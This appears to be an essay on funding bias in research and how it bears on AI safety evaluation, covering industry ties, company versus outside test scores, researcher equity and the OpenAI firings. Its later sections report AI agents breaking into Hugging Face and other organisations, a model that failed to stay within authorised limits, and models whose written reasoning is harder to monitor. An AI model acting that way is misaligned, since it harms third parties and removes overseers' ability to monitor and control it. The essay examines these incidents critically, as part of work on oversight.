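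Charging investors instead also creates a conflict of interest, because someone who already owns a bond may want it rated highly. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes an experiment in which an investor client's position biased participants' ratings, though less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors. The authors call this preliminary evidence. If it holds up, switching from one interested payer to another could replace one bias with another.

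### Animal studies of statins

Industry money doesn't always come with better results for the product. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* (Krauth, Anglemyer and colleagues, 2014) examined 63 animal studies, mostly in rabbits and mice. They tested whether statins, which are drugs that lower cholesterol, reduced atherosclerosis, the build-up of plaque in arteries. The results of 49 of the studies could be combined.

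Statins improved the outcome by an average of 0.73 standard deviations in the 15 animal studies with at least some industry money, and by 1.99 standard deviations in the 23 with only other funders. The gap was very unlikely to be due to chance, and it remained among studies with blinding and among those that accounted for every animal.

*Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons*, an earlier study of the same drugs in humans, covered 192 trials that compared a statin with another drug. About half declared industry funding, and according to Krauth and colleagues, those trials were more likely to favour the sponsor's product, which is the usual funding effect.

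Krauth and colleagues suggest that a drug company's interests change between animal studies and human trials. Animal results help the company decide whether to pay for human trials, and a drug that only seems to work will waste that money. Human trials help it get the drug approved and sold, so flattering results become valuable. Krauth and colleagues even say that companies may gain by underestimating a drug's benefits at the animal stage. But a company that did this too much would abandon drugs that could have made money. It seems more likely that a company wants accurate, perhaps somewhat cautious, results when it will use them to decide whether to spend its own money.

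This explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't test it. Only three of the 63 studies had industry as their sole funder. Of the 47 that named a sponsor, 45 didn't report whether the sponsor had any part in the work, so nobody knows how many of them informed a company's decisions. Some came out after 2010, when doctors were already prescribing statins widely, so they can't have informed the original decision to test the drugs in people.

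Academics have their own reasons to want a striking result, so the independent studies may have exaggerated the benefits. But the industry studies' smaller estimates may not be accurate either. All of the studies had weaknesses that could distort their results. For example, none reported calculating in advance how many animals it needed. Krauth and colleagues also cite a survey of Dutch animal laboratories suggesting that publication bias is worse in industry-funded animal research, so the published industry studies may not be typical.

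Among studies with usable numbers, 9 of 17 with industry money had results that favoured the statin, compared with 18 of 25 without it. But among all the studies, 18 of 19 with industry money drew a favourable conclusion, compared with 21 of 28 without it. Neither difference is statistically significant, but together they suggest that a company might want reliable measurements for its own use and also want them described favourably in public. Early research can also be useful in marketing, as the title of *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* implies. That article calls what is known about industry funding of basic science "not reassuring".

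### What carries over to AI

An outside evaluator that an AI company pays to test a finished model is in much the same position as an auditor in Gujarat. The company has already spent heavily on it, and other people will use the report to decide whether to trust the model. A favourable report helps the company even if it is wrong, at least until something goes badly enough for people to notice. Sponsors of human drug trials have similar incentives, and in both the trials and the Gujarat audits, findings tended to favour whoever was paying.

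Research that an AI company uses to make its own decisions is more like the animal studies. Engineers who want to know why a model keeps making a mistake don't benefit from a flattering answer, because it won't help them fix the mistake. This is one reason to expect interpretability research to be less exposed to funding bias than evaluation, at least when its main readers are the people building the model.

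The same test can be on either side of this line. A company might check what a model knows about dangerous biology halfway through training to decide which data to remove, then run an identical test just before launch to fill in the system card. A bad result during training is useful information, but just before launch it could delay the product. Sorting AI safety work by technique alone would miss this difference.

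The comparison with drug companies is too favorable to AI companies in one respect. If a drug company fools itself about an animal result, it pays for the failed trial. An AI company that fools itself about a model's safety may bear only a small part of the consequences, because much of the harm could fall on other people. So even in research for its own use, it has less reason to insist on accuracy about safety than about the model's performance.

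Bias in AI evaluation would also be harder to detect than false pollution readings. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same pollutant in the same place, usually within a couple of weeks, and compare the numbers. Some people have proposed copying the Gujarat system for AI, but re-checks would work only for tests that another team could repeat on the same version of the model. A second team could count how often a model gives dangerous instructions, but it would have more trouble showing that the first team was wrong to call the problem minor.

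## Has a funding effect been measured in AI research?

Medical researchers have compared company-funded studies with others hundreds of times, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison for AI safety. Researchers have counted how many AI papers have company ties, how often authors disclose those ties, who cites the papers, and which topics companies write about. These counts can show that the field depends on companies, but they can't show that the money changed a result.

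### How common are company ties?

Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, examined 58,687 papers from the main archive of natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech. They found that 27.65% of the papers had at least one author employed by a company. The share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36% in 2022 and was still more than a third in 2024. It was higher at the most prominent conferences than at small workshops.

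Bosten and Kleinberg treat every such affiliation as a conflict of interest. This is broader than the National Academies' definition, because a Google employee who compiles a dictionary of a rare language may have no stake in the result. But Bosten and Kleinberg looked only at affiliations, so they missed university authors with company grants or free computing.

Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, used acknowledgements to identify the funders of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share of papers with company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Public bodies and nonprofits funded about half of the papers from 2018 to 2022. The true company share is probably higher, because authors sometimes forget to thank a funder. Financial ties to companies may also be more common in research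 on AI's effects on society. Gnewuch and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 59% of journal papers on AI's ethical and social implications had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology firm.

Gnewuch and colleagues report that the median company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with no funding. They also report that 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding, but this comparison is misleading because the cut-offs come from each group's own h-index. A company-funded paper needed 570 citations to count as highly cited, while a paper with other funding needed 893.

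They also found that company-funded papers tend to cite one another and to cite newer work. Both effects are small. Papers with other funding, or none, had an even stronger tendency to cite their own kind, and company-funded papers cited work that was, on average, only about three months newer than the work unfunded papers cited. The citation counts matter more for bias, because any slant in company-funded work would reach more readers.

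### Do authors disclose their ties?

Readers can allow for industry ties only if they know about them. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* checked 295 papers on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for authors who had worked for, received money from or collaborated with Meta, X, Google or Microsoft during the three to five years that the journals' disclosure rules cover. It found such ties for 49% of the papers, but readers could have learned of a tie from only 20% of them. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie. About a third of the academic editors who handled the papers also had one.

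The 49% figure makes the ties sound closer than many of them were. A paper counted if just one co-author had a tie, and only 21% of authors had one. The most common tie was past collaboration, which is usually weaker than a salary. But the researchers may have missed many ties. When they compared public records with the editors' CVs, the records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

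Those journals at least require disclosure. Bosten and Kleinberg point out that the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the main conferences in language processing, had no such requirement for authors. Some authors disclose a lot anyway. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) includes a checklist covering funding, free computing, access to models, past jobs, shares and relatives. It reports about $70 of model use, which a Swiss public grant covered. In *AI Security Priorities* (2026), three authors who work for Irregular, a firm that tests models for AI companies, warn that several of their recommendations could expand the market for the firm's services.

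### Do companies avoid awkward topics?

In the social media papers, company ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and rare in research on how the platforms work. One would expect this if companies preferred to blame users, but the researchers couldn't tell whether ties had changed anyone's interests or companies had supported people who already had those interests.

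*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares generative AI research at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with research at six American universities. The researchers collected 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025 and, with the help of a language model, identified 1,178 as safety and reliability research. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment training and on testing models before release, while universities were much more prominent in research on ethics and bias.

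Strauss and colleagues also searched all the papers for risks that arise once people are using a model, such as bad medical information, misinformation and manipulation. They conclude that companies "severely neglect" these risks, which only 4% of company papers covered, but the figure for university papers was only 6%. The search was crude, since it looked for words such as "hospital" and "finance" in titles and abstracts. Only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers were safety research.

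The table gives their counts, with credit for joint papers divided by authorship. The percentages are shares of all generative AI papers, of which 3,578 came from universities and 1,527 from companies.

| Topic | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Misinformation | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Hallucinations and other errors | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |
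| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 (0.4%) | 5 (0.3%) |
| Audits and disclosure | 15 (0.4%) | 7 (0.5%) |
| Copyright | 3 (0.1%) | 2 (0.1%) |

Companies wrote proportionally less about medicine and misinformation but twice as much about hallucinations and other model errors. Commercial interest could explain this, because fixing errors improves a product, while a paper on misinformation may only bring bad publicity. But many universities have medical schools, which could explain the gap in medicine without any bias.

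The strongest reply to Strauss and colleagues is that companies choose different topics because they have different data and skills. Company researchers can train a leading model, so they write about training. A university group that can use only the public version is more likely to study what happens when people use it. Companies also devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability than universities did (16% compared with 12%), which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they avoid the whole subject.

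This reply is less convincing for models already in use. Strauss and colleagues point out that companies have records of what users ask, how models answer and what goes wrong, while outsiders see little of this. If researchers chose topics based on the data they had, companies should publish more than universities about risks that appear after release. Privacy concerns may stop them from publishing, or they may study these risks and keep the results to themselves. A count of published papers doesn't show whether a question went unstudied or was answered inside a company and never published.

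Bosten and Kleinberg suggest comparing what researchers publish before and after they join a company. This would help because researchers keep most of their skills when they change jobs. But they also gain new data, so a change of topic wouldn't prove that the company had steered them away from anything.

### The tobacco comparison

Two other critics, Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, compare large technology firms' influence on AI research with the tobacco industry's influence on public health in *The Grey Hoodie Project*. They imagine more than 10,000 health researchers meeting in 2019 to discuss, among other things, the harm from smoking, at a conference where tobacco companies have funded the event and many of the speakers. Most people would distrust that conference without reading any of the papers. The thought experiment, which Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) quote in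 *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, alludes to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The Abdallas also report that a large majority of the computer science academics they examined had at some point worked for a large technology firm or received money from one.

Casper and colleagues apply the argument to regulation. Companies decide what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. If governments wait for strong evidence of harm before they act, companies have a reason not to produce any. Casper and colleagues therefore want the first AI rules to make companies disclose more.

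They criticise one article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which argued that governments should have strong evidence before adopting policies that commit them heavily. Five of its 17 authors had company affiliations that the article didn't list. One was a vice president at Meta and others had co-founded AI businesses. The authors later added a note that some of them had unlisted affiliations, without specifying which. Readers deserved to know about these affiliations, but the omission doesn't make the argument wrong, and the other 12 authors endorsed it too.

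Bak-Coleman and colleagues think technology is in one way harder to study independently than climate change. Oil companies could hide their own research, but independent scientists could still measure the temperature. Technology firms control much of the data about their products, and outsiders may be unable to check the data they are given. Meta once gave academics a dataset that left out nearly half of the users whose political preferences it had identified. Researchers discovered the omission only after several papers had come out, although nothing suggests it was deliberate.

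These are good reasons to worry, but the case against AI companies lacks a comparison of what researchers with and without company money conclude. Researchers made that comparison for tobacco and found that scientists with tobacco money were less likely to link second-hand smoke to lung cancer.

### Company scores and outside scores

The closest thing to such a comparison in AI is *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), which gathered about 102,000 published test results for 5,816 models. Most come from benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Only one party had published a score for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs. Several organisations had reported the same measure for the same model in 181 cases, and their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of them.

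This much disagreement doesn't amount to a funding effect, because the 94 cases include differences in either direction and some may be between two outsiders. Honest teams can also get different scores because they word the questions differently or let the model write longer answers. Companies seldom publish enough detail for anyone to find out why scores differ. Reuel and colleagues found 180 combinations reported by both the model's developer and an outsider. On average, the outsiders provided 17% of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and the developers provided none.

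Those 180 combinations could still help test whether companies get higher scores just because they know how to get the best out of their own models. That skill should raise scores on dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack, as well as on useful ones. If companies reported higher scores than outsiders for useful abilities but lower scores for dangerous ones, skill alone would be a poor explanation.

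Too few models have both kinds of score for this comparison to show much. According to *The novelty exposed* (2026), only eight of 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download, included any test by a third party. Third parties do more testing after release. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) covers 248 sources that tested released models for effects such as bias, and 211 of them were entirely the work of third parties. But the pressure on evaluators is probably greatest before release.

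### A direct test

An experiment could measure the effect of payment much better than any of these counts. The organisers would recruit qualified evaluation teams and randomly assign half of them to work for the AI company, which would pay them and might hire them again. The other half would get the same fee from an independent fund and agree to take no work from that company for several years. They would need the fee because unpaid teams might find fewer flaws simply from having less time. One team of each kind would test each model, with the same access and the same two weeks.

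Before using the model, both teams would register a plan listing the dangers they would look for, how many attempts they would make and what would count as a serious flaw. They would send their reports to an independent archive, which would publish all of them, including unfinished ones, on a fixed date. Reviewers who didn't know who had paid would then rate how serious each report made the model's problems sound.

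If the company's teams wrote milder reports, that alone wouldn't show who was right, because the other teams might be exaggerating. To find out, the organisers could plant flaws in some of the models and check which teams found and reported them.

The experiment would have to be large. Suppose flaws and test errors are as common as in the earlier example of 1,000 models, the company's teams soften half of their adverse reports, and the two teams make their mistakes independently. The organisers would then need about 85 models for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That could take years if they used only new models from the leading companies. Rating the severity of each flaw, instead of just counting adverse reports, would probably reduce the number of models needed.

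Registering a plan isn't enough. Meta and a group of academics registered their studies of the 2020 US election in advance, but one of the papers disclosed three dozen departures from its plan. Bak-Coleman and colleagues add that Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content during the study period, which the journal's editors and reviewers didn't know about. An AI company could similarly strengthen a model's safeguards quietly, halfway through the test. The teams would therefore need a copy of the model that the company couldn't change, and the company would have to commit to publication before it saw any results. Registration would also be new to most evaluators. Reuel and colleagues' records have a space for a link to a registered plan, and it was empty for all 635 benchmarks.

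The biggest obstacle is that the company would have to agree to the experiment, because developers control access to their models, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out. The companies that volunteered might be the ones with the least to hide. The teams might also be more careful than usual because they would know they were in a study. Because the organisers would assign the teams at random, the experiment would miss any bias that comes from companies choosing lenient evaluators. Adding a third group of teams, picked by the company, would help to measure that bias.

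A cheaper experiment would not need any company's permission. Researchers could show a few hundred evaluators the same records of a released model's behaviour and tell half that they were working for its developer, much as Moore and colleagues did with auditors. Each evaluator would then decide whether the records showed a serious flaw or a weakness that deserved further study. This would show whether payment affects how evaluators classify the problems they find, but not whether it affects how hard they look for them.

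## Can researchers employed by AI companies publish bad news?

An outside evaluator who finds a flaw that delays a launch may lose a client, while an employee who finds the same flaw could lose their job. The finding might reduce the value of the employee's company shares too. Employees also usually need the company's approval to publish. But they see much more than outsiders do, and some of the most damaging facts about AI models have come from the companies that built them.

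### Should safety staff own shares?

Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy in 2025 to help Anthropic design the character of its Claude models, and explained why in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). He planned to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave Anthropic or see its shares lose value, but accepted that the shares might still distort his incentives.

In a comment on Carlsmith's post, a reader called Adam asked why Carlsmith felt comfortable taking shares at all. Adam thought someone in such a job should first make sure they won't lose huge sums if they conclude that further training or release is unsafe. Shares in other AI companies create a conflict too, but Adam thought the employer's shares were much worse, because staff have more influence over their own company's value.

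The simplest remedy is to pay safety staff the same total amount in cash, so that they have no stake in the share price. Carlsmith discussed this, along with the more radical idea of paying everyone at AI companies in cash. Unless the company agrees, a safety researcher can avoid the conflict only by refusing the shares, which make up a large part of the pay. Carlsmith worried that lower pay would make safety jobs less attractive than jobs building more capable models, especially to strong researchers who care about both safety and money. It also seems unfair to expect only safety staff to give up their shares, since senior managers own more shares and have more influence over what the company does.

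Carlsmith also wanted the money, partly to give away and partly for security, family and the freedom to fund his own projects. According to an Anthropic employee in the same discussion, the company adds three dollars for every dollar that relatively early staff donate, on up to half of their shares, and matches later staff one-for-one on up to a quarter. Pledging shares to charity doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because a researcher who wants a charity to receive as much as possible still has a reason to want the share price to rise.

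An Anthropic employee who owns shares in the company replied that the shares hardly affected their decisions. They couldn't recall ever thinking about the shares when arguing internally for something that would cost the company money. Another reader answered that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The experiment with buyers' and sellers' agents supports this, since the buyers' agents greatly underestimated how much their role had shifted their valuations. The employee accepted that outsiders had no reason to take their word for it, but thought that colleagues, a secure high-status job and the pleasure of being in the know were far bigger sources of bias. If so, paying staff in cash instead of shares would leave most of the bias in place.

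Another possible reply is that one person's finding rarely moves a share price much. Suppose a safety researcher at Anthropic has $3 million in shares, of which she would forfeit $1 million if she left now. Her report delays a new model and the share price falls by 2%. If the company was worth $1.5 trillion, that would wipe out $30 billion, but her own loss would be $60,000. Most findings would cost her far less. But if the company fired her over the report, she would lose the $1 million as well as her salary. Even a six-percentage-point rise in her chance of being fired would cost her as much, on average, as the fall in the share price.

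So shares may influence her mainly by making her job more expensive to lose. Paying her in cash instead would remove that extra cost, though she would still have a salary to protect. The same fall in the share price would matter much more to whoever decides whether she can publish. If that were an executive who owned 1% of the company, they would lose $300 million.

Owning shares in their employer might make researchers' warnings more believable, because they stand to lose money. One participant in the discussion thought this could persuade colleagues, who all own the same shares. It would be less persuasive to the public, because many people already believe that AI companies talk about extinction because it is good for business.

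Carlsmith's post was a kind of bad news for Anthropic. He wrote that companies like it are building technology with at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, and that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He showed the post to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it. The company can evidently tolerate blunt criticism from a new employee, at least about the dangers of AI in general. Publishing a test result that could delay one of its products would be harder.

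### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. All three had worked with co-authors from several AI companies on a 2025 paper arguing that developers should preserve people's ability to monitor a model's written reasoning. At OpenAI, Korbak had investigated why monitoring was becoming harder with models like GPT-6 Astra. He was also the company's technical contact for METR's investigation into how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. Balesni worked on that investigation too. Wang helped run a programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

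The fullest account of what led to the dismissals is a Wall Street Journal reconstruction, which appeared in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Over the summer, staff at some AI companies discussed new model designs that could reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal asking companies not to adopt these designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel whose members included Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive and, after OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

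Korbak was also in touch with Greenblatt because METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the records of the Hugging Face attack. They used OpenAI's internal chat system and Signal, a private messaging app. People at OpenAI disagreed about how much METR should see. Korbak says he argued that METR wasn't getting enough access, while OpenAI says that Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to protect the company's intellectual property.

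On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that a new technique made Astra more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI was investigating the leak. Its security team questioned the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see their chats with him. They found that some of the researchers had set these messages to disappear. A week later OpenAI fired the three in separate, simultaneous meetings. Greenblatt denies giving The Information anything confidential.

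The researchers say OpenAI gave them its reasons only verbally. They responded on 8 October in a public letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in posts on X. The table compares their accounts with what OpenAI has said since.

| | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's reply | OpenAI's later comments |
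|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that the company was still writing | Signal wasn't an approved channel, but using it wasn't the only reason for the firings |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as a hint that he had leaked company secrets | He removed sensitive details before sharing anything and kept his managers informed | The same comment about Signal |
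| Wang | She opened an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes | The access itself wasn't a problem |

Korbak believes OpenAI really fired him for his warnings about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni wrote that the company had fired the three researchers "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company.

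OpenAI says it fired the three employees for breaking clear policies on sensitive information and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Its research leaders referred to "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" in a statement that The Indian Express (2026) printed in full. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, the company told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also said it agreed with the letter's recommendations to bring in outside assessors as promised, keep models' reasoning monitorable and let staff speak openly with outside safety groups.

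Neither side has published much that would let an outsider check its account. OpenAI's most serious allegation is that the three mishandled information, but it hasn't said which information, who received it or which rule they broke. It says it generally keeps employment matters private, which is normal for an employer. The researchers' letter mentions permissions and conversations with senior staff but reproduces none of the messages, and some of the Signal chats may no longer exist. The claim that safety advocacy was the real reason rests on timing and on the researchers' view that the official reasons are unconvincing.

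Both accounts could be partly true. An employee might break a rule that managers overlook when less troublesome people break it. The best evidence would then be how OpenAI treated other staff who used Signal to talk to outsiders or opened emails not meant for them. The security team questioned other people during the leak investigation, so the company may already have some of this evidence.

The researchers' earlier public comments don't settle the matter either. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger sympathetic to the researchers, collected several. While still at OpenAI, Balesni wrote that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. These comments support OpenAI's claim that it tolerated criticism, but they are also consistent with the researchers' fear that the company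 has become less tolerant.

Whatever the reason for the firings, they could discourage other staff from reporting problems. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outsiders. This is second-hand evidence from someone with an interest in the dispute, but at least some staff have probably become more careful. According to the letter, staff no longer know what is allowed. Employees who don't know which conversations could get them fired may also avoid ones the company would have welcomed.

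Twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI about the case in a letter dated 29 October, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*. They asked what the three had shared and with whom, why this justified dismissal, and whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They gave OpenAI until 13 November to reply, and also asked Sam Altman, its chief executive, to promise not to fire staff who share safety information.

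The three researchers had feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to end its work with METR. Instead, the company signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors on 16 November. But thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the researchers say the terms fall well short of the employee-like access Altman promised in September.

### Earlier disputes

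Google faced similar complaints in 2020. That December, Reuters reported that the company had introduced an extra review for papers on "sensitive topics", and that managers had asked researchers not to portray its technology negatively in at least three papers. In one case, they told the researchers to "strike a positive tone". The report came weeks after Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's team on AI ethics, left the company in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She said Google had fired her, but the company said it had accepted her resignation. Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI, said the paper ignored relevant research and that the company was working to improve its review process.

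OpenAI's dispute in 2024 was about people who had left the company. That May, the news site Vox revealed that departing employees could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign this agreement. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares, said he was embarrassed by the clause, and promised to fix it. The company then released former staff from their promise not to criticise it. But a threat can silence people even if the company never carries it out, and someone who had signed might not have been free to say what they were leaving out.

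The following month, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that AI companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). They wanted to be able to raise concerns inside their companies and in public without retaliation. In July, five senators wrote to OpenAI after employees warned that it had rushed the safety tests of its latest model. Anonymous whistleblowers had also filed a complaint with the US financial regulator, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*.

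In 2025 the complaints came from OpenAI's economists. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* describes a researcher who left the team that studies how AI affects the economy. OpenAI denied suppressing research and said it had expanded this work since hiring its first chief economist. Both claims could be true, since a bigger team could publish more papers overall while the company held back a few about job losses. Miles Brundage, the former head of OpenAI's policy research, also said when he left in October 2024 that it had become hard for him to publish on the topics that mattered to him.

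Meta gave a similar answer in 2025, when employees accused it of hiding research on risks to children. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including the safety of young people, in its virtual reality division since 2022. Readers can't judge the accusation from that number without also knowing how many studies Meta stopped or changed.

Only some of the research in these disputes was about the safety of AI models, but in each case the company could review the work or restrict what its authors said about it. Companies have legitimate reasons for this, since a paper might reveal a trade secret, personal data or a security weakness that someone could exploit. Even Anthropic, which agreed in the autumn of 2026 to give METR's staff employee-like access, told its employees not to share details of how its models are designed. But an outsider who sees only that a paper never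 appeared can't tell whether the company was protecting a secret or its reputation.

### Bad news that companies published

Companies do sometimes publish findings that make them look bad. OpenAI admitted that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship product, was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. This was awkward because the company relies on that reasoning to catch misbehaviour. Pachocki has also said publicly that the ability to monitor models in this way is "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction", as Korbak and colleagues note in their letter. Some of the bad news was already public, because The Information had published its story two days before OpenAI began releasing Astra. But a system card takes longer than two days to prepare, and OpenAI had been publishing research on the subject well before then.

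Anthropic's disclosure in July 2026 may have been more embarrassing. Three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured security tests dating back to April. One model, Mythos 5, released a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). Anthropic announced this about two weeks after Hugging Face disclosed that someone had attacked it, when every AI company could expect questions about its own agents. The organisations that Anthropic's models had attacked might also have found out for themselves. A company gains less from hiding something that others may soon discover, so disclosures like this are weaker evidence of openness than a report on a problem that only the company could see.

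Bad findings can also change what a company does. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised limits during internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Someone at OpenAI must have reported that result candidly enough for managers to act on it, at a real commercial cost. This is strong evidence against the idea that in-house evaluators only tell managers what they want to hear. It is weaker evidence about publication, because the news came out through the Wall Street Journal.

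Staff at different companies have also jointly criticised the whole industry. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the US government to slow the development of the most advanced AI so that safety work could catch up. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 of the signatories worked at OpenAI. Wang later put the total at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8–10% of the staff at the leading companies. In September, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the idea of pacing.

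So many signatures make it hard to argue that AI company staff are too frightened to speak, but signing a petition is safer than publishing a test result. No company could easily fire hundreds of people at once. The petition revealed nothing confidential and asked for rules that would apply to every company. A researcher with an alarming result about an unreleased model would have far fewer colleagues sharing the risk, and would need the company's permission to publish the evidence.

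Staff have some power over their employers too. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that companies fear their staff will decide they are working for the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and hire good people. If so, a company that suppresses a serious finding risks losing the researchers who know about it, and possibly seeing the finding reported in the press. This pressure probably works best for dramatic findings that many employees know about, and would do little for a minor result that only two or three people have seen.

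### How much goes unpublished?

Readers can count the damaging findings that a company publishes, but they can't tell what share of the total that is. Suppose one company finds 10 serious problems in a year and publishes 8, while another finds 40 and also publishes 8. The two look equally open to outsiders, and the second might even look better if it publishes its 8 most dramatic findings. Nobody outside an AI company has a list of its safety tests comparable to the US drug regulator's records of antidepressant trials.

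Independent investigators with full access to a company's records could estimate how many serious problems it has not published. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They mark and release some fish, then check what proportion of a second catch is marked. Suppose an AI company has published 12 serious problems, and investigators who search its records for themselves find 10, 4 of which were already published. This would suggest that the company has published about 40% of its serious problems, so the total would be around 30, with about 18 unpublished.

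The estimate assumes that the investigators are as likely to find an unpublished problem as a published one. But a dramatic incident is probably easier to find in the records and harder for the company to keep quiet. The two lists would then overlap more than the estimate assumes, and the true number of unpublished problems would be higher than 18. The company could also make the estimate useless by choosing which records the investigators see.

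A lawsuit might provide a more direct count. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which the state's attorney general called "one of at least 80 cyber incidents". His office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents that many times during testing but hasn't answered detailed questions about them. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, and notified the organisations affected. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), no court has tested the allegations. If the figure of 80 is right, outsiders can compare it with the number of incidents OpenAI has published. They would still need to know how serious each incident was, since a company could reasonably decide not to publish a report on every minor one.

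Congress has had similar trouble getting details. In August, Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who later led the letter about the firings, asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their security incidents. Both sent some, but the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) said neither had been open enough and that OpenAI had failed to release the logs he requested. Companies often have the strongest reasons to protect the most informative records, because logs of a cyberattack may contain trade secrets or show other people how to repeat it.

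Some bad news never becomes a finding because nobody looks for it. According to the House Democrats' letter, which cites the New York Times, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. Constantin adds that, according to the lawmakers, OpenAI didn't mention these warnings when it replied to Casar in August. If the account is accurate, the employees were free to raise their concern and executives heard it. But a company that doesn't properly monitor its tests records fewer failures, so it would look safer than it is even if it published every failure it recorded.

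## What do outside evaluators give up in exchange for access?

An outside evaluator could look for failures that a company doesn't record, but only if the company gives it access. Before releasing a model, the company decides who can test it, for how long and on what terms. An evaluator that refuses all payment still needs this access, and the company can choose someone else next time.

METR lists 22 assessments of AI risk since March 2023, and AI companies cooperated in 19 of them. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, Chinese models that anyone can download. METR takes no payment for these assessments, but it could have done few of them in the same depth without the companies' help.

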